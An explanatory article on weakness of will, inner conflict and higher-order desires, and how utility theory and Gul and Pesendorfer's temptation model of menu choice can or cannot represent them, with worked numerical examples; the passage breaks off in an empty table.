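# Inner conflict and higher-order desires in formal models of preference

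## What are akrasia, inner conflict and higher-order desires?

Inner conflict occurs when a person's motives pull towards incompatible actions. Higher-order desires are desires about desires, such as the wish to be rid of a craving. Philosophers have long discussed both alongside akrasia, or weakness of will, which is freely and knowingly acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Economists and decision theorists approach these topics from a standard model that describes an agent by a single ranking of options. The ranking is usually written as a utility function, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options, and the agent chooses the option with the highest number. Whether such a model can represent a divided person depends on the kind of division and on what the model contains.

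### One smoker

Ruth, a smoker, has concluded that it would be best to stop, but after dinner she lights a cigarette anyway. She could have refrained, and even as she lights it she thinks she would do better not to. This is akrasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) describes it as free, intentional action contrary to the agent's "better judgment", which means only her judgement about which option is better overall. Someone who eats chocolate mousse, knowing that dry cereal would be healthier, is not akratic if he thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall. Nor is a smoker who thinks cigarettes are bad for her lungs but worth it.

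People can also act akratically without losing control. J. L. Austin's example is a diner at a college high table who takes two portions of an ice-cream bombe when there is one for each person. He gives in to temptation calmly, without snatching or gobbling. The judgement that an akratic person acts against may be right or wrong. Huckleberry Finn judges that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, and his failure to do so is akratic even though that judgement is terrible.

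Inner conflict is broader than akrasia. Ruth wants the cigarette, and she also wants healthy lungs. Suppose that the next evening her craving is just as strong, but she doesn't smoke. She has acted as she judged best, so she isn't akratic, but she still had conflicting desires. Whether a person is conflicted depends on the motives she has, not on which one she acts on. Akrasia requires some conflict, since Ruth must see something appealing in the cigarette to smoke it intentionally.

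Suppose Ruth also wishes she did not crave cigarettes. This wish is a second-order desire because it is about one of her own desires, whereas the craving is about smoking. She could lack this wish while the rest of her story stayed the same. Another smoker might think it best to stop because of the expense, smoke anyway, and have no view about her craving, or even enjoy it because it makes the first cigarette of the day so good. She would be akratic without wishing to want otherwise. Ruth has that wish even on the evening when she holds out and so is not akratic.

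### Davidson's puzzle about akrasia

Many philosophers have doubted that akrasia is possible. Plato's Socrates flatly denied it. The modern discussion mostly starts from a 1970 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, whose puzzle a handout on MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) lays out as three claims. Slightly reworded, they are:

- P1. If an agent wants to do x more than she wants to do y, and believes herself free to do either, then she will intentionally do x if she does either of them intentionally.
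- P2. Whenever an agent judges x to be the better thing to do, and y the worse, she also wants to do x more than y.
- P3. There are akratic actions: sometimes an agent intentionally does what she judges to be worse, while believing herself free to do the alternative.

Let x be leaving the packet alone and y be smoking. Ruth judges x better, so by P2 she wants x more. She believes she is free to do either, so by P1 she does x if she does either intentionally. But she intentionally does y. Each of the three claims looks true on its own, but it seems they can't all be true.

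R. M. Hare rejected P3. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, the function of a judgement such as "I ought to stop" is to guide conduct, so it must entail an answer to the question "What shall I do?" Only a command to oneself ("Let me stop") answers that question, and anyone who sincerely assents to such a command carries it out if she can. So anyone who does not stop either cannot stop or does not really judge that she ought to. Hare thought that apparent akratics were either unable to resist their desires, like Medea, or were using "ought" in an inverted-commas sense, to report what other people think. Some people surely fit each description, but it is much less plausible that everyone who has ever drunk too much fits one or the other, and Austin's diner seems to fit neither.

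Giving up P2 also creates a problem. If judging an option best had no special connection to wanting it, Ruth's behaviour would be no odder than that of someone who thinks one stone is the roundest on the beach and picks up another, yet it does seem odder. Alfred Mele takes a more moderate view, that evaluation matters to motivation but a want can be stronger or weaker than the person's evaluation would support. For instance, a reward close at hand can move a person more than she thinks it is worth. This fits the cigarette after dinner rather well. But if Ruth's want is much stronger than her evaluation supports, she starts to look like the victim of an alien force, and it becomes unclear whether she smokes freely.

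Davidson kept all three claims by distinguishing two kinds of "judges better". On his account, a judgement that stopping is better *all things considered* is conditional, meaning that stopping is favoured in the light of all these reasons. An unconditional judgement is simply that stopping is better. The encyclopedia entry compares a detective who grants that the whole body of evidence points to Colonel Mustard but has not concluded that Mustard did it. Ruth, on this account, makes the conditional judgement but never the unconditional one. P2 applies only to unconditional judgements, so the three claims are consistent. She is still irrational, because she violates what Davidson called the principle of continence, which is to perform the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons.

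Some people, however, seem to act against even an unconditional judgement. Michael Bratman described Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine though he needs an early start the next day. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam answers that he thinks it best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam never quite reached the conclusion he has just stated. Most later writers have found that hard to accept, and have looked for a way to allow action against an unconditional judgement while keeping some connection between judgement and action.

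### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Davidson's puzzle concerns a gap between judging and doing, while Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) concerns a division within a person's desires. Frankfurt calls a desire to do or not to do something a first-order desire. He uses "want" very broadly, so Ruth can want to smoke even if she is unaware of wanting to, also wants to refrain, or would rather die than do it. Many first-order desires never lead to action. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted.

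A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. A person can have one without wanting to act on the first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to desire the drug, though he may have no desire for it now. He does not want to take it, and he may sensibly arrange things so that he could not take it if the craving came.

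Ruth's wish is usually different. She already has a desire to abstain, and she wants that desire to be the one that moves her. Frankfurt calls wanting a particular desire to be one's will a second-order volition. The physician has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt held that second-order volitions, and not second-order desires in general, are essential to being a person. He called a creature with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. Pomona College lecture notes on the paper summarise this class as including all non-human animals, young children and some adults. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on.

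Frankfurt worked this out with a set of drug addicts who may all behave alike:

- The unwilling addict wants the drug and wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. It loses. He can say, puzzling as it sounds, that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own.
- The wanton addict may feel the same two pulls. He has no preference about which of them wins, so when the craving prevails he has lost nothing that he cared about at the second order.
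- The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and wants the craving to move him.

For Frankfurt, freedom of the will is the freedom to have the will one wants. The unwilling addict lacks it because his will is not the one he wants. The willing addict also lacks it, because his craving would move him even if he did not want it to. But Frankfurt says the willing addict still takes the drug freely and of his own free will, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. The wanton lacks freedom of the will too, because he has no second-order volition for his will to match.

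Ruth is an unwilling smoker who wants to be free of her craving. If she came to suspect that this wish was only a fear of what the neighbours think, she might want to be rid of the wish too, which would be a third-order desire. The definitions allow still higher orders. Scanlon, in *Reasons and Passions*, says that the notion of a desire being a person's own has proved elusive. Whether higher-order desires have any special authority is disputed. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that they do not explain which desires people ascribe to someone's true self.

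### Preference, utility and choice

Decision theorists start from preferences, which rank two objects. A desire has only one object, and a person can desire both to smoke and to refrain. The basic notion is the preference relation A ≽ B, which means that the agent considers A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent when both hold. She therefore cannot strictly prefer both A to B and B to A in the same ranking.

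Preferences, like desires, can be first-order or higher-order. A preference for smoking over not smoking is first-order, and a preference for having one first-order preference rather than another is second-order.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions that make the relation a proper ranking. Completeness requires that for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. This allows an agent to find two options equally good, but not to have no view about how they compare. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. If an agent's strict preferences run in a circle, someone can charge her for a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that leaves her worse off than at the start.

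Suppose Ruth ranks three options from best to worst: stopping smoking altogether, cutting down to one cigarette a day, and carrying on as now. A utility function represents her ranking if it gives a higher number to whichever of two options she strictly prefers, and equal numbers if she is indifferent between them. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 do this, and so do 100, 2 and 1. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. At this stage, the numbers record only the ranking, not an amount of pleasure or of anything else, so any other numbers that keep the order work equally well.

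Comparing gambles requires numbers that represent how much more one outcome is preferred to another, as well as the order of the outcomes. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

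John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get such numbers, using preferences between lotteries. Set the utility of carrying on as now at 0 and that of stopping at 1. Now offer Ruth a treatment that makes her stop with probability p and otherwise leaves her as she is. If she is indifferent between the treatment and cutting down for certain when p is 3/4, then cutting down gets a utility of 3/4. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

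EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

A treatment that works nine times in ten has an expected utility of 0.9, so she should prefer it to cutting down. One that works half the time has an expected utility of 0.5, so she should refuse it.

This procedure assumes that Ruth values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which that is so. Her ranking of lotteries has to be complete and transitive, and it has to satisfy two further axioms:

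- Continuity. If B lies between A and C in her ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that she would refuse every small chance of it for the sake of some improvement. This sounds wrong when the outcome is death and the improvement is ten dollars, but people do cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.
- Independence. If A is at least as good as B, then mixing each of them with the same chance of the same third thing leaves their order as it was. If Ruth prefers stopping to cutting down, she should also prefer "heads I stop, tails I get a holiday" to "heads I cut down, tails I get a holiday".

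An agent's ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents her as maximising expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ruth's utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 could equally be 1, 4 and 5. Leonard Savage later extended the approach to cases where the probabilities aren't given, by deriving the agent's probabilities and utilities from her preferences.

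The agent then maximises utility by choosing an available option with the highest utility, or the highest expected utility where there is risk. This means only that her choices fit a ranking with the right structure. She need not calculate utilities or aim to maximise them. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people. Two people may rank all the options, including lotteries, in the same way, even if one would be delighted with the top option and the other considers it merely the least bad.

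### Three readings of "preference"

The axioms constrain the preference relation but don't specify what it means to prefer one option to another. On one reading, to prefer A to B is to be disposed to choose A when both are on offer. This is the view behind revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists. It makes completeness easy to satisfy, because a person who has to choose will choose something. There is a similar view in the philosophy of mind, where the most widely held theory takes a desire to be a disposition to act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire.

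Most philosophers and decision theorists instead read preference as a judgement, so that to prefer A is to judge it better, or more worth choosing. A preference in this sense can explain a choice, whereas a disposition to choose comes close to redescribing it. Completeness is a much stronger assumption on this reading. A thoughtful person might well have no settled judgement about how two more people learning to read compares with two more people living to sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

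In everyday speech, "prefer" often means liking one thing more than another, that is, getting more pleasure from it, rather than choosing it or judging it better. What people like more can differ from what they choose and from what they judge better. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, point out that addicts need not like what they are addicted to. They may get no pleasure from the drug, expect none and see nothing good in it, yet still want it. Fear of withdrawal doesn't always explain this, since alcohol and heroin addicts often relapse long after withdrawal is over.

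So whether Ruth prefers smoking to not smoking depends on what "prefers" means. She is disposed to choose smoking after dinner, but she judges it better not to smoke, and she may have stopped enjoying cigarettes years ago. Davidson's P1 and P2 together amount to the claim that choice and judgement rank the options alike whenever a person acts freely and intentionally, but Ruth's rank them differently on the evening she lights up.

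## What does a single fixed utility function rule out?

Ruth's evening with the cigarette does not fit the standard model because she judges abstaining better than smoking but chooses to smoke, and a single utility function cannot represent both rankings. Taken separately, her judgements and her choices could each satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

Let u be that function, and make two assumptions. Ruth judges x better than y exactly when u(x) > u(y). When she is free to do either, she does y only if u(y) ≥ u(x). Now suppose she judges abstaining better and freely smokes:

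- From her judgement, u(abstain) > u(smoke).
- From her choice, u(smoke) ≥ u(abstain).

No two numbers satisfy both lines, so the model rules out acting freely against one's own judgement. Its assumptions are close to Davidson's P1 and P2, except that they use a number where Davidson uses "wants more". Hare's theory also rules out such action.

A theorist can avoid the contradiction by letting u represent only Ruth's judgements or only her choices. If u represents her judgements, akratic evenings are possible, but u doesn't predict them. If u represents her choices, smoking gets the higher number and the model leaves out her judgement. Either way, her akrasia is a mismatch between u and something u does not represent.

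### Paying to lose an option

Suppose that before dinner Ruth can pay a neighbour a small fee to take her cigarettes away for the night. If she pays, her menu for the evening (the set of options she will later choose from) contains only abstaining. If she doesn't, it also contains smoking. A standard agent would never pay the fee.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a "standard" decision-maker as one who judges a menu by its best item. The value of a menu A is then

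U(A) = the largest u(x) for any x in A.

If A contains everything in B, the best item in B is also in A, so U(A) ≥ U(B). A larger menu is therefore never worse than a smaller one inside it. This rules out a preference for commitment, which means strictly preferring a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it. A fee only makes the smaller menu less attractive. (The argument leaves aside cases in which removing an option changes what other people do.)

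In the standard model, according to lecture slides from Columbia University, a single utility function represents choice from menus, and the choice between menus depends only on the highest utility available in each. This best-item rule assumes both that Ruth expects to choose tonight by the ranking she has now and that the options she passes over make no difference to her. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example, someone who wants a vegetarian lunch may avoid a restaurant that also serves hamburgers, either because she expects to give in and order one or because she expects to resist but find resisting unpleasant.

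The assumption that extra options never do harm is weaker than the best-item rule, but it is enough to rule out a preference for commitment. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people for whom a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, but for whom two menus combined can be better than either alone. Someone who doesn't yet know whether she will feel like fish or steak might prefer a menu with both. She breaks the best-item rule, but she never prefers to have an option removed.

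### Torn and calm agents

On the evening when Ruth holds out, she is still torn. Carl, an occasional smoker, also abstains that evening, but he hardly cares either way. Suppose, for illustration, that their motives had measurable strengths:

| | For abstaining | For smoking | Net preference for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Carl | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ruth and Carl both rank abstaining above smoking, so any utility function that represents one ranking also represents the other. Their preferences between lotteries also match if they have the same net score for every outcome and each ranks lotteries by average net score.

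The model allows Ruth to be torn, but a function that keeps only her net ranking doesn't show that she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point, that expected utility theory cannot describe the reasons behind an agent's preferences. Some methods do represent the competing considerations. In multiple-criteria decision analysis, for example, a person has one ranking for each dimension of value, and an overall ranking combines them. Under certain assumptions the overall ranking fits expected utility theory, but the final utility function leaves out any conflict between the separate rankings.

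This applies only to conflict that ends in a definite ranking. If Ruth's motives left two options unranked, her preferences would be incomplete, and the completeness axiom would rule them out.

### Preferences as objects of preference

Ruth also wishes that she did not crave cigarettes, but a preference relation on her three options (stopping, cutting down and carrying on) can't express that wish. Such a relation compares only the options, and her wish is a preference for having one ranking of them rather than another. There are six strict rankings of three options, and none of the six is one of the options.

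No axiom limits the list of things a person ranks to items like cigarettes and lunches, though. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of expected utility theory in which agents rank propositions, and "Ruth prefers not smoking to smoking" is a proposition. In the 1970s, Jeffrey and the economist Amartya Sen both made early attempts to fit higher-order preferences into decision theory. Adding such preferences to the list is easier than saying how they should affect the choices a person makes with the ranking she has.

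### Random error

Perhaps people do maximise a single function, but clumsily. Ruth would then smoke on some evenings by mistake, even though u(abstain) is higher. Models of noisy choice make this idea precise. AI researchers use them widely when they try to infer what people want from what people do. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one in that field, Boltzmann rationality. The probability of a choice c is proportional to an exponential of its expected utility:

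P(c) ∝ exp(β · EU(c))

The rationality parameter β runs from zero, where choice is completely random, towards infinity, where the agent always picks the best option. With two options whose utilities differ by a gap Δ, the formula gives

P(worse option) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

With a gap of 4, the results are as follows:

| β | How often the agent takes the worse option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 26.9% |
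| 0.5 | 11.9% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.03% |

At β = 1, the formula predicts that Ruth would smoke on six or seven evenings a year, which might describe somebody who has nearly given up. The formula cannot describe Ruth if she smokes on nine evenings in ten and thinks each time that she would do better not to. Because βΔ is never negative, it never gives a probability of smoking above one half. Letting β vary with the time of day does not help, because even if β fell to zero every evening after dinner, she would smoke on only half of those evenings.

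A researcher could fit the model to Ruth's habit in two ways. The first is to give smoking the higher utility, by about 2.2 if β is 1. The model then treats the evenings when she abstains as the mistakes, which is the reverse of what she thinks. The second is to make β negative, at about −0.55. The model would then predict that she tends to choose the worse of any two options, including the lower of two salaries, and nothing else about Ruth suggests that.

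When the agent has more than two options, it can still choose something worse than the best option most of the time. No worse option is more likely than a better one, but the probabilities of many worse options can add up to more than half. If the researcher counted 55 brands of cigarette as separate options, each 4 units worse than abstaining, Ruth would smoke slightly more than half the time at β = 1, but this would not credibly explain her habit.

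Other kinds of noise have the same limit. In random-utility models, a random disturbance raises or lowers the utility of each option, and the agent chooses the option with the higher resulting utility. If the disturbances to the two options are independent and follow the same distribution, each option is equally likely to gain from them, so the agent still can't choose the worse option most of the time. A disturbance that favoured cigarettes every evening could produce that pattern, but such a steady push is a second motive, even if the modeller calls it noise.

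Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to noisy models more generally, because people depart from the optimum in systematic ways. For example, people react to how a choice is framed and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Ruth's lapses are systematic too, since they come after dinner and always go the same way. Noise also doesn't help distinguish her from Carl, because Boltzmann choice depends only on the gap between two utilities. If Ruth and Carl both have a gap of 1 and the same β, they slip equally often.

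### Sen's complaint about the single ordering

In akrasia, a ranking that records what a person judges best does not describe what he does. Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes four uses of a ranking. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2006), he complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and use it to reflect his interests, measure his welfare, summarise what he thinks he should do and describe what he does. Such a person may be "rational" in the limited sense that his choices are consistent, but Sen wrote that if he has no use for the distinctions between these things, he "must be a bit of a fool".

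In Sen's main example, which doesn't involve weakness of will, you learn that someone is torturing other people. If the knowledge makes you sick, your concern is what Sen calls sympathy, and stopping the torture would make you better off. If you feel no worse off but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, he calls your concern commitment. (This is different from a preference for commitment, which concerns menus.) Commitment interested Sen because it "drives a wedge" between what a person chooses and what is good for him, as Understanding Society's *Amartya Sen's commitments* quotes him. An ordering with "act to stop it" at the top correctly describes the committed person's behaviour, but if it is also used to measure his welfare, it implies that he gains by acting, and he may not.

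Decision theorists have a partial answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it is a common misconception that utility has to be selfish, and that a utility function can give great weight to moral considerations. This is right, so a committed person can have a utility function. But the answer requires giving up the claim that utility measures welfare. An economist who uses Ruth's purchases to work out how much a tobacco tax would harm her is assuming that claim again without saying so.

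Another economist, John Harsanyi, had already given each person two orderings, one ethical and one subjective. Understanding Society reports Sen's objection that this provides no basis for choosing when the two disagree. Sen proposed a ranking of rankings instead. He also argued that we can't tell how important commitment is from observed choices alone, and that the evidence has to include introspection and discussion. His own example supports this, since someone acting from sympathy and someone acting from commitment might do exactly the same thing.

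### Redescribing the outcomes

The descriptions used so far, "smoke" and "abstain", leave out a lot. Defenders of the standard model can reply that an outcome should include everything the agent cares about, and that people care about more than what they end up eating or smoking. On this view, the exclusions result from listing the outcomes carelessly and would disappear with a better list.

Decision theorists already make this move elsewhere. The best-known case is the Allais paradox, in which 100 numbered tickets determine the prize:

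| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

People tend to prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. The last column is the same for both options in each pair, so by the independence axiom it should make no difference. Without that column the two choices are identical, so anyone who prefers L2 to L1 should also prefer L4 to L3. One response is that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a different outcome from winning nothing when that was likely anyway, because the first brings regret. If we describe the two $0 outcomes differently, the usual preferences no longer violate the axiom.

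The same treatment works well for commitment. Gul and Pesendorfer let an agent rank pairs of a menu and the item she chooses from it. A vegetarian lunch with no hamburgers on offer is then a different outcome from the same lunch with hamburgers on offer, and she may prefer it. She can therefore want the smaller menu while having a single ranking that doesn't change between morning and lunchtime.

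It can also represent Ruth's wish. If outcomes include states of mind, she can rank abstaining without a craving above abstaining with one, and she may pay for a treatment that removes the craving. But this ranking may not capture everything she wants. A person can wish to be rid of a craving simply because it is unpleasant, as she might wish to be rid of a headache, and Frankfurt had more than that in mind.

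The gain is smaller for inner conflict. Ruth's outcome is now described as abstaining after a struggle, and Carl's as abstaining calmly. But they might feel the same about struggles, in which case the same utility function over the longer list of outcomes represents them both. That function records how much each would mind being torn, but to tell which of them is torn, we have to look at the outcomes each actually faces.

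Describing the options in more detail does not let a single utility function accommodate akrasia, because the argument against it did not depend on what x and y stood for. The description of smoking could include the craving, the glass of wine and the bad day at work. If Ruth takes all of that into account, still judges that abstaining is better, and freely smokes, the same two contradictory inequalities follow. A defender could insist that she must really have judged smoking better in those circumstances, but this repeats Hare's denial that akrasia happens. If the defender instead accepts that she judged abstaining better, the function represents only her choices.

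### What redescription costs

If descriptions of acts and outcomes can include anything, every possible course of behaviour maximises some utility function. To construct one, we can describe each act together with everything that happened before it, then assign a utility of 1 to the act the agent performs at that point and 0 to every alternative. Even someone who pays to trade in a circle maximises such a function, because holding A after three trades and a fee is a different outcome from holding A at the start.

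How much predictive content this destroys can be counted in a simple case. Over thirty evenings on which Ruth either smokes or abstains, there are 2³⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.07 billion. Each of these versions of the model gives her a strict preference on every evening:

| What a description may include | Patterns the model allows |
|---|---|
| Only smoking or abstaining | 2 |
| Also whether she had wine with dinner, which she did on some evenings | 4 |
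| Also the date | All 1.07 billion |

If the description includes whether Ruth has drunk wine, a researcher who has seen her smoke once after wine can still predict that she will smoke every time after wine. But when the description also includes the date, observing her on twenty-nine evenings provides no information about the thirtieth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about rationality, that if any preferences count as consistent under some description, expected utility theory sets no standard for being rational.

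Including a rejected option in the description of an outcome also creates a technical problem for Savage's version of the theory, which requires agents to have preferences over artificial combinations of states and outcomes. If an outcome is "winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400", some of these combinations make no sense, because they pair that outcome with a state in which nobody offered a certain $2,400. Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem because it requires preferences only over propositions that the agent considers possible. However, her preferences may then no longer determine her probabilities and utilities.

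Defenders have two replies to the charge of triviality. One is to limit which details a description can include. The limits might be empirical, so that a modeller adds a detail only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. They might also be normative, so that a description can include regret, which is reasonable to care about, but not the date by itself. The theory then has content, but the content comes from the limits rather than from the idea of maximising utility. Gul and Pesendorfer, for example, assume that an item the agent doesn't choose never makes her better off, and that only the most tempting item on the menu affects her. Their model would be wrong about someone for whom two cakes on the table were worse than either cake alone because temptation adds up.

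The other reply is to accept that the theory forbids nothing and use it to organise what we know about a person's beliefs and desires. This is coherent, but "Ruth maximises utility" would then be true whatever she did, so it couldn't explain why she smokes or count as evidence that she is undivided.

A single fixed utility function rules out only some kinds of inner conflict. If a person is ever akratic, freely acting against her own judgment of what is best, no single function can represent both her judgments and her actions, however finely the outcomes are described. If the outcomes leave out menus, histories and states of mind, a function that values each menu by its best item also can't represent a preference for commitment or preferences about preferences. Including more in the outcomes can accommodate both, but the model then predicts only as much as the limits on what can be included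 allow. When inner conflict ends in a definite ranking, the utility function is the same as it would have been without the conflict.

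## Can one ranking of menus represent temptation?

A person who pays to remove an option from her menu breaks the rule that a menu is as good as its best item. She can still have a single ranking if she ranks menus as well as meals. Gul and Pesendorfer worked out what that ranking looks like if temptation is her only departure from the standard model. They showed that one can recover two utility functions from it, one for what she would commit herself to and one for what tempts her.

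### Two periods and four axioms

In the morning, a diner picks a menu, and at lunchtime she picks a meal from it. She eats nothing until lunchtime. Write {salad} for a menu that offers only a salad, and {salad, burger} for one that offers both. The items can also be lotteries over meals, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The axioms are all about how she ranks menus in the morning, and three of them are familiar:

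- Order. Her ranking of menus is complete and transitive.
- Continuity. A tiny change to the items on a menu never makes its value jump.
- Independence. If she prefers menu A to menu B, she also prefers a mixture of A and a third menu C to the same mixture of B and C.

The half-and-half mixture of menus A and C contains an even-chance lottery for every pairing of an item from A with an item from C. If each menu has two items, the mixture has four lotteries. Each lottery matches a plan of the form "heads I have this from A, tails I have that from C". Suppose a coin decides which menu the diner gets, and she doesn't mind whether it lands before or after she chooses. Then the usual argument for independence applies, because C is equally likely to come up whether it is mixed with A or with another menu B.

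The fourth axiom is new. Let A ∪ B be the menu that contains everything on A and everything on B. A standard diner who likes A at least as much as B is indifferent between A and A ∪ B, since only the best item counts for her. Gul and Pesendorfer replace this with Set Betweenness:

If A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B.

The combined menu can now be worse than A, but never worse than B. To see why, suppose the diner would choose x from the combined menu, where y is the most tempting item. If x is on A, A is at least as good as the combined menu, because she could choose x there and face no more temptation. If y is on B, the combined menu is at least as good as B, because y tempts her just as much on B and the combined menu offers every choice that B does. If x and y are on the same menu, the combined menu is exactly as good as that menu.

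A diner who would rather have only salad than only a burger can therefore rank the three menus in three ways:

- {salad} ~ {salad, burger} ≻ {burger}, where ~ means indifference. The burger does not tempt her.
- {salad} ≻ {salad, burger} ≻ {burger}. The burger tempts her, but she expects to resist it.
- {salad} ≻ {salad, burger} ~ {burger}. She expects to give in, so having a salad on the menu as well is worth nothing to her.

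### The formula

Gul and Pesendorfer's theorem is that a ranking of menus satisfies all four axioms if and only if there are two expected-utility functions, u and v, such that this formula represents it:

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

On a menu with one item, the v terms cancel and leave u(x). So u is the diner's commitment ranking, which is how she ranks meals when she will have no choice at lunchtime. The other function, v, is her temptation ranking. Its role is easier to see if we rearrange the formula:

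U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) − c(x, A)], where c(x, A) = max over y in A of v(y) − v(x)

Here c is the cost of self-control, which measures how much more tempting the most tempting item on the menu is than the one she picks. It is zero if she picks the most tempting item. The largest v on the menu is the same whatever she picks, so at lunchtime she does best by picking the item with the highest u + v.

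An observer could recover v by keeping the salad on the menu and changing the temptation next to it. If {salad, burger} is worth 6, {salad, fries} is worth 7, and she would resist both times, then the burger is one unit more tempting than the fries. In the proof, Set Betweenness implies that any finite menu is as good as some pair of items on it, one she would choose and one that tempts her most, so a formula that works for pairs also works for longer menus. The functions u and v share a unit because each unit of temptation she resists lowers the menu's value by one unit of u.

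### Resisting and giving in

Suppose u(salad) = 10, u(burger) = 4 and v(salad) = 0. The value of the menu with both items depends on how tempting the burger is:

| Menu | v(burger) = 4 | v(burger) = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 6 | 4 |
| Burger only | 4 | 4 |

When v(burger) is 4, u + v is 10 for the salad and 8 for the burger, so the diner eats the salad and the menu is worth 10 − 4 = 6. When v(burger) is 8, u + v is 12 for the burger and still 10 for the salad, so she gives in and eats the burger, and the menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4. She switches when v(burger) reaches 6, the difference in u between the two meals. The menu's value falls by one for each extra unit of temptation up to that point, then stays at 4 however tempting the burger becomes.

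In the first case she would give up up to 4 units to remove a burger she won't eat. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, points out that, similarly, a ban on smoking in public places might benefit former smokers who would have stayed off cigarettes anyway, because it would save them the effort of resisting.

The formula can also distinguish Ruth, who was torn, from Carl, who was calm. If we treat the strengths of their motives for abstaining (10 and 1) as u(abstain) and those for smoking (9 and 0) as v(smoke), and set everything else to zero, the menus have these values:

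| Menu | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining only | 10 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Smoking only | 0 | 0 |

For both of them, u + v is one unit higher for abstaining, so they abstain when they have the choice. But Ruth would pay to have the cigarettes taken away, and Carl wouldn't. A ranking of menus can therefore show a conflict that a ranking of options doesn't, at least if the person foresees the conflict and minds it.

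Wanting commitment differs from lacking self-control. Gul and Pesendorfer show that the desire for commitment grows as u and v move apart, whereas self-control grows as u + v and v move apart. One person can therefore want commitment in more situations than another person does and also resist temptation in more situations.

### Overwhelming temptation

Suppose we multiply v by a larger and larger constant and leave u alone. Resisting becomes more and more costly, and in the limit the diner always takes the most tempting item:

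U(A) = max of u(x) over those x in A with v(x) ≥ v(y) for every y in A

If several items tie as most tempting, she takes the one with the highest u. She still judges menus by u, but v now determines what she eats.

This diner violates Continuity. Suppose two burgers are nearly identical, but one is slightly less tempting than the salad and the other slightly more. She eats the salad when the first burger is next to it and the burger when the second is, so a tiny change to the menu makes the menu's value jump. Gul and Pesendorfer therefore weaken Continuity, and their weaker axioms allow exactly two kinds of agent, one for each formula. The diner who always gives in behaves like the agent in an earlier model by Robert Strotz, but the preferences of Strotz's agent change between morning and lunchtime. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences throughout, and by her only ranking she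 is better off without the temptation.

### Several temptations at once

*Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) describes a dieter who wants to eat only broccoli. Adding chocolate cake to the menu makes it worse for her, and so does adding potato chips, but adding both is worst of all. The menu with all three items is the union of {broccoli, cake} and {broccoli, chips}, so under Set Betweenness it cannot be worse than both.

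They give two explanations. The dieter may not know whether she will crave something salty or something sweet, in which case a second snack makes it more likely that she will face a temptation she can't resist. Or she may have both cravings at once and find two snacks harder to resist than one. Their numbers fit either explanation:

| | u | v₁ (salty craving) | v₂ (sweet craving) |
|---|---|---|---|
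| Broccoli | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cake | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Chips | 0 | 6 | 0 |

If she will have one craving or the other with equal probability, a menu's value is the average of the values Gul and Pesendorfer's formula gives for v₁ and v₂. If she has both cravings, she incurs both costs of self-control.

| Menu | One craving, not known in advance | Both cravings |
|---|---|---|
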